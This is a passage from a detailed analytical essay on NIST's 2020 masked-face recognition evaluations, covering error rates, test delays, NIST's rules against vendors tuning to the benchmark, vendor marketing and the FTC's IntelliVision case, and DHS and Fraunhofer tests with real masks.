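Even at the top of the range, 999 impostors in 1,000 fail. But the operator would have no sign of the change. The gates would open more readily for everybody, and complaints would go down. NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces*, the press release for the second report, gives the example of a phone, which a stranger is far more likely to unlock if the owner was wearing a mask when enrolling.

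This probably happens because the software counts the mask as part of the face, so two strangers in light-blue masks have half a face in common. The first section's ten invented scores show how this could help both genuine travellers and impostors. Suppose the shared mask adds 0.15 to every score and the threshold stays at 0.62. The weakest genuine score rises from 0.48 to 0.63 and passes, so FNMR falls from 0.2 to 0. The strongest impostor score rises from 0.55 to 0.70 and also passes, so FMR rises from 0 to 0.2. The operator could keep that impostor out by raising the threshold to 0.72, but bare-faced travellers have to pass the same threshold, and it would now reject two in five of them instead of one in five.

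NIST's drawn masks may exaggerate the effect. The October slides, which showed rises of 30 and 100 times on sample algorithms, used the same wide, light-blue mask throughout, so the two masks in a pair had the same color and nearly the same outline. A floral mask at check-in and a black one at the gate would look less alike, making a false match less likely. Real surgical masks, however, do look very much alike.

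Two of the tested algorithms, idemia-006 and pensees-001, kept roughly the same FMR whichever photographs showed a mask. Their FNMR was also about the same with one mask as with two. Ngan and colleagues sketched one design that would behave this way. The software first checks each image for a mask. It extracts one set of features from the whole face and another from the region around the eyes if the face is bare, but only the eye-region set if the face is masked. It then compares whole faces when both are bare and eye regions otherwise, so the score never uses features from the mask.

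The error rates for low masks fit this explanation. A mask worn below the nose leaves the nose visible, so software that uses every visible part of the face should reject fewer travellers. DeepGlint's algorithm did, rejecting only about a third as many with the low mask as with the medium one. Idemia's new algorithm rejected 3,270 travellers per 100,000 even with the low mask, nearly seven times its rate on bare faces, and Pensees's rejected 3,090. The Idemia and Pensees algorithms both ranked around 25th on low masks but in the top ten on medium ones. They seem to have ignored the whole lower face whenever they detected a mask.

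The choice of product therefore depends on whether the person in the photograph on file is wearing a mask. A border agency with unmasked passport photographs would have done better with DeepGlint, which rejected fewer than half as many masked travellers as Idemia. Idemia was the safer choice for an airport that enrolled passengers with their masks on.

In July, Ngan and colleagues had listed this case as untested, but wrote in their summary that "masks do not impart adverse false match security consequences". In November the same sentence began with "masked probes", which limits the claim to masks in the photograph taken at the gate.

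### Where the 264 days went

The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Mask wearing spread over several weeks, so that date is only a convenient starting point for measuring the delay.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Pandemic declared | 0 |
| 18 March | Last submissions before the gap | 7 |
| 25 March | NIST reports that submissions are closed | 14 |
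| 24 June | First new submissions | 105 |
| 27 July | First mask report, on older algorithms | 138 |
| 8 October | Online leaderboard includes newer algorithms | 211 |
| 30 November | Second mask report | 264 |

Privacy International, summarizing NIST's page, gave 24 June as the day the study would reopen, and the submission dates in report 8331 agree. None of the report's 152 algorithms is dated between 18 March and 24 June, three are dated 24 June, and eight more arrived by the end of that month. The tables omit expired software, so a submission in April is possible but unlikely. The halt also affected fingerprint testing. A NIST staff member who signed as Greg (2020) told fingerprint developers in June that their evaluations were resuming, with a queue of submissions to work through. Rank One (2020) described the benchmark update of 27 July as the first since the pandemic paused reporting.

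Noticing the problem took little of this time. NIST's lead scientist was discussing the mask study with the trade press in April, so NIST had a plan within 50 days of the declaration.

Most of the wait for the first report went into building and running the test. NIST had to write the program that drew the masks, then run the algorithms. At the limit of one second per image, a single processor would need about 60 days to run one algorithm on 5.2 million masked photographs, and nearly 15 years to run all 89, for one kind of mask. NIST spreads the work over many machines, and many algorithms may have been faster than the limit, but the amount of computation helps explain why only one of the nine mask variants had results for every algorithm. Publication added almost nothing to the wait, since the pages of the first report are time-stamped 24 July, three days before its release.

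The 98-day pause in submissions delayed the second report but not the first, which needed no new software. During the pause, developers could not have a mask-ready algorithm tested, however early they finished it. Some seem to have been waiting, since eleven algorithms arrived in the first week after submissions reopened. Idemia submitted a much-improved algorithm on 6 July, three weeks before NIST published the earlier version's 65% rejection rate. The July report's figure for Idemia was therefore correct for installed systems but already out of date for anyone about to buy.

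After the reopening, NIST had to decide how long to wait for entries. In July it had said it planned to test mask-ready algorithms "later this summer", and by the end of August it had received 47 of the 66 entries. A report that closed then would have included Idemia's gain but missed those of Tevian and Fujitsu, whose algorithms arrived on 11 and 30 September. Buyers would also have had the warning about pairs of masked photographs perhaps two months sooner. The last algorithm in the second report is dated 5 November, so NIST was able to test a late entry and add it to the tables within the 25 days before publication.

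The online leaderboard eased the trade-off, because NIST could add results there without writing a report. By 8 October it showed scores for newer algorithms, 53 days before the report came out. The false matches between masked faces became public in the conference slides of 27 October. A buyer who followed the website and the conference therefore waited about seven months for results on new software, while one who relied on the formal report waited nearly nine.

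### What became of the mask tests

In the October slides, NIST promised a third report, on one-to-many searches with masks, for the first quarter of 2021, but it doesn't seem to have appeared. The one-to-many benchmark was itself delayed, with no new edition between 24 March and 14 December 2020. When it resumed, NIST added two sets of photographs, one from airport immigration lanes and one from traveller kiosks. The March 2021 edition, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021), lists six kinds of image, none of them with masks. A lack of images is very unlikely to have been the obstacle, because NIST had drawn its masks on the same sort of photographs as those from the immigration lanes.

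In November 2021, *NIST Quality Evaluations* (Grother, 2021) still listed the mask report as last updated in 2020, with a new edition expected that month. In March 2025, NIST's program page still presented report 8331 as its latest on masks.

The missing search test mattered because false matches add up when a system compares one face with many. A boarding gate might search the photographs of 300 passengers on a flight, all taken at check-in. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a stranger matches at least one of them is 1 − (1 − FMR)³⁰⁰. At an FMR of one in 100,000, that is 0.3%. If masks in both photographs raise the FMR tenfold, it becomes 3%, and a hundredfold rise makes it 26%. Search software doesn't always compare faces pair by pair, so the true figures could be higher or lower. An airport planning such a gate in 2021 could get only a rough estimate like this from NIST's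 results.

Two other planned studies also remained undone. In November, Ngan and colleagues again postponed the breakdown by demographic group until more capable algorithms arrived, although by then they had several. They also had not photographed anyone in a real mask. No later NIST mask report included either study.

The leaderboard did continue. Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a vendor's summary of NIST's results as of December 2023, counts 263 algorithms and gives the lowest masked FNMR as 0.60%, against 0.13% on bare faces. The best masked figure in 2020 had been 2.4%. Neurotechnology's own rate had fallen from 17.7% to 0.75%. The comparison is inexact because the later test combined five kinds of drawn mask and may have used a stricter FMR. Still, three years after report 8331, the leading products rejected masked travellers about as often as a respectable product of early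 2020 had rejected bare-faced ones, though by then most countries had dropped their mask rules for travellers.

The one-to-one benchmark seems to have dropped masks since then. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, based on results the company reviewed on 19 October 2026, describes six current comparisons, which cover mugshots, mugshots taken twelve or more years apart, visa and border photographs, heads turned by 45 degrees or more, and kiosk pictures, but no masks. The page still shows the mask scores as a historical record from March 2023, when the track had 319 entries. The current list also omits the photojournalism set, in which hair or hands hid parts of some faces. On this evidence, the benchmark has fewer covered faces in late 2026 than it had in March 2020.

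NIST also considered treating a mask as a fault in the photograph. In his 2021 slides, Grother proposed testing software that estimates what fraction of the nose and mouth is hidden, so that a camera operator could retake the picture. He left open the question "Do we care about nose occlusion at all?" Retaking photographs suits a passport office, where staff can ask people to uncover their faces, but it doesn't help a hospital that wants to identify its staff in masks. The NIST figures available to the hospital are three years old and cover software that vendors have probably replaced.

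## Rules against tuning to the test, and how vendors used the results

When NIST reopened its benchmark in June 2020, developers knew it would test their software on masked faces. They could raise their scores by building software that coped with masks, or by tuning to the test, which means changing a product so that its score rises without an equal gain in real use. NIST's existing rules against tuning made it hard to copy the test photographs or enter repeatedly, but they did little to stop a developer from training software on imitations of NIST's drawn masks.

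### What each rule prevents

A developer may submit one algorithm every four calendar months. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that the rule is meant to "limit the rate at which developers can tune to the test data" and to save computing time. Each submission gives the developer a new set of error rates. A developer who received these every week could keep whatever changes improved them and drop the rest, without knowing why the changes worked, but three submissions a year make this very slow. The limit still applied in April 2025, though NIST reserves the right to change it at any time.

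NIST also gives developers no training images and no samples of the test photographs, so they cannot tune their software to those faces. It supplies a few images for the validation step, but these may not resemble the ones in the test.

During the test, the software may use only the computer's main memory. With network access, it could send the secret photographs to its developer or pass each comparison to a larger system elsewhere. If NIST detects an attempt to reach a server or other outside resource, it stops all of the developer's tests, deletes its reports and may make the violation public. Products that run only in the cloud therefore cannot take part. Amazon said it did not take part because it could not separate its face recognition from its cloud platform, according to Biometric Update's *Little overlap between NIST facial recognition testing leaders and U.S. government providers*.

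Entrants must be identifiable organizations, with their own email domain and a "non-trivial web presence". Otherwise one company could enter under several names and get several submissions every four months. But the rule does not always reveal who wrote the software. Both mask reports list Moontime Smart Technology, and Biometric Update named the Chinese company CloudWalk in a headline as the developer behind it. CloudWalk has no entry under its own name in either report, so there is no sign that it used the second name to get around the limit.

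Finally, NIST publishes results under the organization's name. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), which covers the one-to-many test, forbids anonymous entry. An organization can withdraw without a public record only until NIST receives its software. If it could withdraw later, it could wait for its score and let NIST publish only a good one. Trial entries can also hurt a developer, because the main results page shows only its two latest algorithms, and a weak experimental entry can push a better, older one off the page.

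### Picking a lucky version

Suppose a developer submits 30 versions of an algorithm that are all equally accurate, with a true FNMR of 0.003. Their measured rates will still differ a little by chance. The typical size of a chance error, called the standard error, depends on N, the number of independent genuine comparisons:

standard error = √(0.003 × 0.997 / N)

With a million comparisons, this is about 0.000055. The best of 30 equal versions will on average look about two standard errors better than it really is, a gain of 0.00011. (A common upper bound on this average, √(2 ln 30) standard errors, gives 0.00014.) On a smaller test, the same trick would pay much better:

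| Genuine comparisons | Standard error | Average gain from picking the best of 30 | FNMR the developer could advertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00055 | 0.0011 | 0.0019 |
| 100,000 | 0.00017 | 0.00035 | 0.0026 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000055 | 0.00011 | 0.0029 |

NIST's 3.2 million genuine comparisons at the border were not all independent, because the same person often appeared in more than one, so a million is a reasonable guess at the effective number. The real gain would probably be even smaller, since the 30 versions would mostly fail on the same difficult photographs. The developer would need nine years and eight months to submit them all at one every four months. Travellers would not notice 11 fewer rejections in 100,000, but the improvement could change a developer's rank. On bare faces in July 2020, Dahua in fourth place and DeepGlint in fifth were only about 10 rejections in 100,000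 apart.

A developer who uses each test score to design the next entry can raise the score without improving the system. Dwork, Feldman, Hardt and colleagues (2015) showed this in *The Reusable Holdout*, using data with random labels, which no method can predict more than half the time. They had 10,000 records for training and another 10,000 for testing, each with 10,000 random features. They selected features that appeared to predict the label in both sets and built a classifier from 500 of them. It scored about 63% on the test records, because they had used those records to select its features, but only 50% on new ones. They proposed revealing a test result only when it clearly differed from the training result, and adding a little random noise to it.

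*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies the same problem on competition leaderboards. In the attack it describes, a contestant submits sets of random answers, keeps those that score better than chance and combines them by majority vote. The false gain grows with √k, where k is the number of submissions, while the gain from picking the single best submission grows only with √(ln k). For 1,000 submissions, these factors are about 32 and 2.6. The paper's defense, also called the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats that best score, so the contestant learns nothing from small chance differences.

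NIST publishes detailed error rates for each algorithm and limits how many algorithms each developer can submit. This suits buyers better than the Ladder, a leaderboard method that reports a new score only when it clearly beats the developer's previous best, because buyers need to know when a product gets worse. The Ladder would have hidden Rank One's November 2020 figures, which showed that its new algorithm rejected far more masked travellers than its June one.

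### Learning one set of photographs

These defenses all depend on the test photographs being a random sample of the faces that matter to the buyer. They do not help when all the test photographs share a feature that is rare elsewhere.

NIST's border pictures came from Logitech webcams, according to the October 2020 slides by Ngan and colleagues, and an attendant in a hurry pointed the camera. A developer could learn how these pictures look without seeing any from the test, because a public NIST collection contains photos taken with the same camera and procedure.

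Suppose that retraining lowers an algorithm's FNMR on border pictures from 0.0030 to 0.0025 but raises it on phone pictures from 0.0060 to 0.0070. The border gain is about nine standard errors, too large to be luck, and testing a million more pictures from the same webcams would only confirm it. The change is a real improvement for the border agency, but a bank that checks its customers' phone pictures would be buying a less accurate algorithm even though its rank had improved.

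The four-month limit slows this kind of tuning because the developer gets fewer scores to learn from. NIST also ranks developers on several image sets, which makes tuning less rewarding. But NIST can detect tuning only with photographs from another source.

### Drawn masks were easy to copy

A developer could copy the masks drawn for the mask tests exactly and add them to millions of its own training photographs. In an appendix to the July report, Ngan and colleagues published the version of the open-source Dlib toolkit they had used, the type of face detector, and the facial landmarks that defined each mask. Other researchers needed these details to check and repeat the work, and the 2021 study *Masked Face Recognition* used this method to draw blue masks.

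Much of what software learned from pictures with drawn masks, especially to rely more on the eyes and forehead, would also help with real masks, but some of it might not. The edge of a wide drawn mask follows the wearer's jaw, so it still shows the shape of the lower face, which a loose cloth mask hides. The drawn mask's flat color is also easier to detect than creased fabric in uneven light.

The results by color provide a rough check for narrow training. In July, NIST had run only one mask on every algorithm, a light-blue one. Software trained mainly to handle that mask should do worse on other colors. The table gives the percentage of genuine travellers rejected with a wide mask at medium coverage, from the second report by Ngan and colleagues:

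| Algorithm | Submitted | Light blue | Black | Red | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu, new | 30 September 2020 | 4.3 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| CyberLink, old | 27 February 2020 | 21.2 | not run | 25.9 | not run |
| CyberLink, new | 31 July 2020 | 13.7 | 16.1 | 42.9 | 13.2 |
| Canon (Beijing), old | 11 December 2019 | 16.7 | not run | 38.3 | 18.6 |
| Canon (Beijing), new | 5 August 2020 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
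| Dahua, new | 13 August 2020 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.1 |

Fujitsu's algorithm, submitted two months after the July report, fits the pattern. It ranked sixth with light-blue masks but 21st with black ones. CyberLink's new algorithm did better than its old one with light-blue masks but much worse with red ones.

Neither case is strong evidence of tuning to NIST's test. CyberLink submitted its algorithm four days after NIST published the method, leaving almost no time to train on it. Canon's old algorithm, which predates any mask test, was also much worse with red masks. A company that trained on pictures of ordinary surgical masks to serve its customers might end up with the same weakness in other colors.

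No developer has been publicly proven to have cheated on the mask tests, and Ngan and colleagues mention no violation in either report's summary. Training on drawn masks broke none of the rules described above. Because developers submit only compiled code, NIST would have had more trouble catching software that detected the flat masks and treated them specially, much as some diesel cars did with emissions tests.

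### One algorithm for masked and bare faces

NIST ran every one-to-one algorithm submitted since the start of the pandemic on both masked and unmasked photographs, rather than creating a separate competition for masks. Ngan and colleagues explained that real systems would have to process both, especially since the photograph on an identity card usually shows a bare face.

NIST tested the same version of each algorithm on masked and bare faces and listed both error rates in the same row of the table. With separate entries, a company could have submitted a different algorithm for each test and advertised both scores as if a single product had achieved them.

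Because NIST set a single threshold on bare faces, the test also put algorithms that always ignored the lower face at a disadvantage. Such an algorithm would have had to tell bare-faced strangers apart by the region around the eyes, and would probably have given more of them high similarity scores. NIST would then have had to raise the threshold, and the algorithm would have rejected more genuine travellers, with or without masks. To do well, an algorithm therefore had to use the whole face when there was no mask, as in the design that Ngan and colleagues sketched.

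The test design discouraged algorithms that specialized in masked faces but did not exclude them. An algorithm from Beihang University ranked 15th with the light-blue mask and 69th on bare faces. On bare faces it rejected about 960 travellers in 100,000, three times as many as the leading algorithms. A hospital whose staff always wore masks might reasonably have chosen it, but the bare-face results gave an airport a reason not to.

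### What the four-month limit costs after a sudden change

The limit on submissions also slows honest developers. A company that submits an algorithm the day before conditions change has to wait four months before NIST will test one made for the new conditions. For companies that submit as often as they can, the average wait would be two months.

In 2020 the submission limit did little harm at first, because NIST had closed the benchmark until 24 June. Of the developers who returned with a new algorithm, only CyberLink, Panasonic, Tech5, Gorilla Technology and AiMall had submitted recently enough for the limit to still apply on that day. AiMall's limit was the last to expire, on 12 July. Panasonic may have been waiting for its limit to expire, since it submitted on 6 July, three days after it was allowed to. The other four submitted at least two weeks after their limits expired.

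A second attempt was harder to fit in. Idemia submitted on 6 July, so it could not submit again until 6 November, one day after the date of the last algorithm in the second report. Rank One was the only developer with two new algorithms in that report, dated 26 June and 5 November. Any other company would have had to submit its first attempt at handling masks by early July to get another chance if that attempt went badly.

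Allowing every developer one extra submission would have used more of NIST's computing time but hardly weakened the protection against tuning. With one more score, a developer could gain almost nothing more by luck and would learn only a little more about the photographs. NIST's rules let it change the limit, so it could allow an extra submission whenever it adds a new kind of image. It seems not to have done so in 2020, since all the submission dates in the two mask reports fit the usual four-month interval.

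### How vendors advertised their ranks

Vendors had good reason to care about small differences in rank. An executive at the American subsidiary of the Japanese company NEC said that federal agencies "don't make buying decisions without checking with NIST", according to a *Wired* article cited by Biometric Update. The head of Ever AI, later renamed Paravision, described "a pretty steady stream of customers" since its results came out.

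Ever AI had come seventh in the one-to-one test, in a field led by Russian and Chinese companies, and it advertised its position among Western ones. Other companies have made similar claims:

- Keyless, a British company, entered the top 50 in one category and announced that it had beaten all its direct competitors, according to Biometric Update's *Keyless debuts on NIST biometric face verification evaluation*.
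- ROC, formerly Rank One, claimed first place among American developers, according to Biometric Update's *Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE)*.
- On its own website, Neurotechnology advertised third place for masked faces, and a place in the top 5% for the same comparison without masks.

Such claims can be true and even useful. The US State Department chose Idemia to screen passport applications partly because NIST had found it more accurate than other suppliers outside Russia and China. An agency that will not buy from certain countries needs that comparison. But a company can choose among several image sets and define its competitors in many ways, so a middling algorithm can often lead some list. Because the company advertises only the list where it did best, the reader faces the same problem as with the best of 30 equal versions.

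NIST does little to prevent this. Its agreement lets participants use their results as they like, as long as they link to the program's website and state that NIST does not endorse any product or company.

The agreement also lets a developer submit software that is not in use or commercially available, as long as it is stable. A company could therefore submit a large, slow model and sell a smaller one that runs on a cheap door lock without breaking the rules, and the published tables would not show this. A buyer can guard against it by having the vendor state in the contract which tested version the product contains.

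By July 2020, several vendors were also offering systems that they said could handle masks, without NIST figures to support the claim. Ngan and colleagues had not tested these systems for the first report and knew of no other large, independent and public evaluation. Buyers had to rely on the vendors' claims until October, when NIST's leaderboard included newer algorithms.

### The case against IntelliVision

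In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, used NIST's results in a case against IntelliVision, whose face recognition software let people unlock home security systems. According to the complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company had told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. It had submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, but as of 19 December 2023 none of them ranked in the top 100 by false non-match rate (FNMR).

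The FTC also objected to the company's claim that it had trained the software on millions of faces, when it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The company had also advertised "zero gender or racial bias", although NIST's results showed that its algorithms' error rates varied with sex and region of birth. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, fully supported the accuracy charge. On bias, he argued that equal error rates are only one possible definition, but that a company that does not define the term must be able to back up every reasonable reading of its claim.

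IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC announced its complaint together with an order that prohibits the company from misrepresenting its software's accuracy. The order became final on 13 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *FTC investigation into IntelliVision regarding alleged bias in its AI facial recognition*.

The FTC's case against IntelliVision depended on NIST's practice of publishing poor results under the vendor's name. If vendors had been able to enter anonymously, or withdraw after seeing their scores, the FTC would have had no public ranking to cite. But publication alone did not stop IntelliVision's claims. More than four years before the FTC acted, the July 2020 mask report showed that the company's 2019 algorithm rejected 4.6% of unmasked travellers, which ranked it 74th out of 89, and 90% of masked ones.

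### Objections from Oosto and FaceTec

In 2022, two vendors argued that NIST's benchmark was a poor guide to products like theirs, Biometric Update reported in *Face biometrics vendors Oosto and FaceTec identify limitations to NIST FRVTs*. Oosto sells face recognition for video surveillance. Its marketing chief, Dean Nicolls, wrote that even the pictures NIST calls "wild" are fairly clear and well lit, with the camera at about face level. The benchmark did not test whether software could pick a person out of a crowd, or how well it worked with poor video cameras and extreme angles. Nicolls said he wanted to help buyers understand the test, and asked NIST to develop one for surveillance.

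Oosto stood to gain if surveillance customers paid less attention to NIST's rankings. But it had been among the leaders of the one-to-one test under its former name, AnyVision, so its objection was not just a reaction to poor results. The objection also agrees with NIST's account of its own work, since Ngan and colleagues listed the lack of uncooperative people and uncontrolled settings among the limits of the mask study. NIST had tested face recognition in video in 2015 and 2016, outside the vendor test, and it opened another round with *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024). It is unknown whether Oosto's request had anything to do with the new round.

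FaceTec first criticized a test that NIST was planning for software that detects spoofing, such as someone holding a photograph up to the camera. The company called the standard behind the plan outdated and wanted NIST to include attacks that feed a fake video directly into the system. Shortly afterwards, it announced a 3D face recognition product and claimed a false match rate of one in 125 million. The benchmark uses only flat images, so it could not test this product or Apple's Face ID. Grother and colleagues had written in their 2019 FAQ that they did not expect to run any tests with 3D images.

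FaceTec had an obvious interest in persuading buyers that a ranking without its product was incomplete, but the ranking was in fact incomplete. The omission also meant that NIST had not checked FaceTec's claimed rate of one in 125 million. By the 3/N rule of thumb, supporting that rate requires at least 375 million independent impostor comparisons. NIST makes far more comparisons than that with its visa photographs, but those images are two-dimensional.

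## Tests with people wearing real masks

In late September and early October 2020, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested how well complete systems, including their cameras, worked when people wore masks. It had 582 volunteers go through a mock airport checkpoint in Maryland, with and without their own face masks. NIST had drawn masks onto existing photographs, so it could not measure in its two reports how often a camera would fail to take a usable picture of a masked traveller.

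### The 2020 Biometric Technology Rally

The test was the third annual Biometric Technology Rally, which DHS's Science and Technology Directorate holds at its Maryland Test Facility. The organizers had planned to study how well systems handle families and other small groups, but switched to masks when the pandemic began, according to Nextgov's *DHS Works to Improve Biometric Scanning of Masked Faces* (2020). Arun Vemury, who directs the department's biometrics center, called NIST's July study "a first order test", cheap and quick because it ran entirely on computers. Some algorithms had lost little accuracy on the drawn masks, which persuaded his team that a test with people was worth running.

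Companies supplied the cameras and the matching algorithms. DHS chose six camera systems, fewer than usual because of distancing rules. *Facial Recognition Research Needs* (Vemury, 2020) reports about 7,000 pictures, roughly the total that one masked and one unmasked picture of each of the 582 volunteers at each camera would give (582 × 6 × 2 = 6,984).

DHS later ran the matching algorithms on these pictures. AFCEA reported 60 combinations of six cameras and ten algorithms, though other accounts mention 13 algorithms. Since every algorithm received pictures from every camera, DHS could tell a weak camera from a weak algorithm. It published the results under code names, so a buyer could look up a product only if the vendor revealed its code name.

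The main measure was the identification rate, the share of volunteers whom a combination both photographed and correctly found in a gallery of stored pictures. This is a one-to-many search, which NIST had not tested with masks. DHS announced preliminary rates on 4 January 2021, and they appear in Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS finds facial recognition tech in COVID-19 mask wearers up to 96%* and Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks*:

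| Combination of camera and algorithm | Identified, bare-faced | Identified, masked |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the 60 | about 100% | about 96% |
| Median | about 93% | about 77% |
| Worst | 11% | 4% |

The 96% in both headlines is the result for the combination that performed best with masks. The median combination missed nearly a quarter of masked volunteers. The announced rates also leave out false matches, in which a system mistakes a stranger for somebody in the gallery.

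The announcement came 299 days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic and only 35 days after NIST's second report. Testing people was faster than one might expect, probably because DHS already had the building and the research team, and had already planned a Rally for that year.

### Losses at the camera and losses in matching

A masked traveller can fail at two points. The camera may take no usable picture, or the algorithm may fail to identify the person in the picture. At the Rally, the cameras failed to acquire an image in 6% of attempts on bare faces and 14% on masked ones, Biometric Update reported. In another 1% of masked cases, the algorithm could not find the face in the picture. Set beside the median identification rates, these figures give a rough breakdown for 100 volunteers:

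| Outcome | Bare-faced | Masked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera took no usable picture | 6 | 14 | +8 |
| Picture taken, person not identified | 1 | 9 | +8 |
| Identified | 93 | 77 | −16 |

About half of the additional failures therefore happened at the camera, and a test that starts with finished photographs would have missed them. The split is approximate because the camera figures may be averages while the identification rates are medians. The algorithms identified about 90% (77 of 86) of the masked volunteers whom the camera did photograph. A vendor could truthfully quote that figure to an airport whose system would identify only 77% of all masked travelers.

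Reports of the best result differ. DHS announced a masked identification rate of about 96%, but the Japanese company NEC put its algorithm's rate at 98.7% with the best camera, according to Biometric Update's *NEC America explains top biometric accuracy finish for masked faces*. NEC's figure may leave out people the camera failed to photograph, or it may come from DHS's later, more detailed results.

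Masks may cause problems besides the exposure problems that Ngan and colleagues had warned of. The Rally's one iris recognition system captured an image from 80% of bare-faced volunteers but only two thirds of masked ones, even though a mask leaves the iris uncovered. Perhaps the system searched for a whole face before locating the eyes, or breath from the mask fogged people's glasses.

At the 2021 Rally, DHS tested 50 combinations of cameras and algorithms on 601 people. Three quarters of all errors occurred while taking the photograph, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* (2022). The systems had to handle each person in under five seconds without staff. On average, they identified 95% of people without masks and 86% with them. Comparing this 86% with the previous year's 77% would misstate the progress, because the 77% is a median and the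 set of cameras had changed. If three quarters of the errors on masked faces also arose at the camera, the algorithms failed to identify only three or four masked people in 100. An airport with that problem needed a better camera, which NIST's rankings of algorithms could not help it choose.

DHS also published the demographic comparison that NIST had postponed. DHS required a system to photograph and identify at least 95% of people. Without masks, 32 of the 60 combinations from 2020 met this standard for white volunteers and 22 met it for Black volunteers, according to AFCEA's *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition* (2021). Biometric Update's *DHS finds masks cause jump in face biometrics errors for some races* reports that none met it for Black volunteers wearing masks.

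The camera can cause part of such a gap. Sirotin and Vemury (2021) modeled the similarity scores of 148 combinations from the 2019 and 2020 Rallies. The measured lightness of a person's face helped predict the score in 61% of the models, and self-reported race in only 6%. In earlier work, they had found that the effect of lightness varied by camera. They suggested better lighting and camera placement, which an operator can change without waiting for a new algorithm.

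### From the test hall to the airport

Vemury expected the technology to reduce the number of people taking off their masks at airports. On a flight with 300 masked passengers, the best combination would have left about 12 for staff to check by other means, and the median one about 69. But DHS had no plan in late 2020 to deploy the systems it had tested, Nextgov reported. VentureBeat's *U.S. Department of Homeland Security tested technology that can recognize masked faces* mentioned one possible use, the border agency's Simplified Arrival program, which was then expanding to more airports.

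The Rally's figures are forecasts for such a program, and real rates could differ in either direction. An officer at the border can take a second picture or ask a passenger to lower the mask, which would raise the final success rate. But tired passengers with luggage may pay less attention to the camera than test volunteers, which could lower it. To show how well the system handles masks, an operating figure would have to separate passengers identified with their masks on from those identified only after taking them off.

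### Real and drawn masks on the same people

The Rally tested real masks, but its headline figures don't show how misleading NIST's drawn masks were, because the two tests used different cameras, people and types of search. Naser Damer and colleagues at the Fraunhofer research institute in Darmstadt compared the two kinds of mask directly. Their work began with 24 people in *The Effect of Wearing a Mask on Face Recognition Performance* (2020), published in the same month as NIST's first mask report, and later expanded to 48.

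The participants filmed themselves at home with fixed webcams on three different days, first bare-faced and then in any mask they liked. The researchers took ten frames from each video. They used frames from the first day as reference images and frames from the other two days as probes. They also drew blue masks on the bare-faced probes using NIST's published method.

*Masked Face Recognition* contains results for three academic programs and a commercial one from Neurotechnology. The table gives the percentage of genuine comparisons that each rejected when the reference image showed a bare face:

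| Program | Real mask, FMR 1% | Drawn mask, FMR 1% | Real mask, FMR 0.1% | Drawn mask, FMR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotechnology | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| ArcFace | 3.4 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| VGGFace | 47.6 | 14.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 |
| SphereFace | 57.8 | 31.7 | 79.2 | 46.3 |

Without masks, Neurotechnology's program and ArcFace made no errors. Tests with drawn masks understated how much real masks reduced accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons, often by half or more. The exception was ArcFace at the stricter false match rate.

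These percentages leave out pictures in which the software found no face. The three academic programs shared a face detector, whose failures excluded 4.4% of comparisons with real masks and 5.1% with drawn ones. NIST would have counted these failures as rejections. That would raise ArcFace's rejection rate at an FMR of 1% from 3.4% to 7.7% with real masks and from 1.3% to 6.3% with drawn ones, and narrow the gap between the two. Lighting may explain some of the remaining gap, because half of the real-mask pictures were taken with the room lights on and all the drawn-mask pictures with them off.

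Drawn masks therefore probably made face recognition look somewhat better than it was. I would not use these ratios to correct NIST's figures, though, because other differences between the tests mattered far more than whether the mask was real. Neurotechnology's two algorithms in NIST's second report rejected 34.5% and 17.7% of travellers in drawn masks, while its product here rejected about 1%. NIST required a false match rate 100 times lower than the strictest one in the table, used border photos taken in a hurry, and may have tested different versions of the software.

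Masks also affected people's judgment, which matters because an officer takes over when a gate rejects someone. Twelve experts who develop biometric systems compared pairs of pictures from the same collection and made no errors on bare faces. When the pictures showed real masks and were tightly cropped, the experts rejected 4.0% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 1%. They rejected none when a wider crop showed more of the hair. However, hair is an unreliable cue when the passport photograph is several years old.

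Drawn masks gave more misleading results when both pictures showed a mask. *Extended evaluation of the effect of real and simulated masks* (Damer, Boutros and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a masked reference image helps to recognize a masked person. With real masks, the masked reference made the three academic programs less accurate and Neurotechnology's more accurate. All four results were reversed with drawn masks, probably because the drawn masks were practically identical in both pictures and the real ones were not.

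The results nevertheless support NIST's warning about masked pairs. Impostor scores rose in all four programs when both people wore real masks, though the study is too small to show whether false matches would have increased by close to the 10 to 100 times that NIST measured.

*The Effect of Wearing a Face Mask on Face Image Quality* (Fu, Kirchbuchner and Damer, 2021) found that real masks lowered the scores that four programs gave face pictures for usability. The paper's recognition error rates come from the earlier study of the same 48 people, so they do not independently confirm that study's results.

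### A competition with real masks only

Developers who trained on drawn masks could still have made progress on real ones. *MFR 2021* (Boutros, Damer and colleagues, 2021) gives some evidence of this. It reports on a masked face recognition competition that tested 18 entries from ten teams on private pictures of 47 people in real masks, collected the same way as Damer's. Ten entries beat the baseline, a strong academic program.

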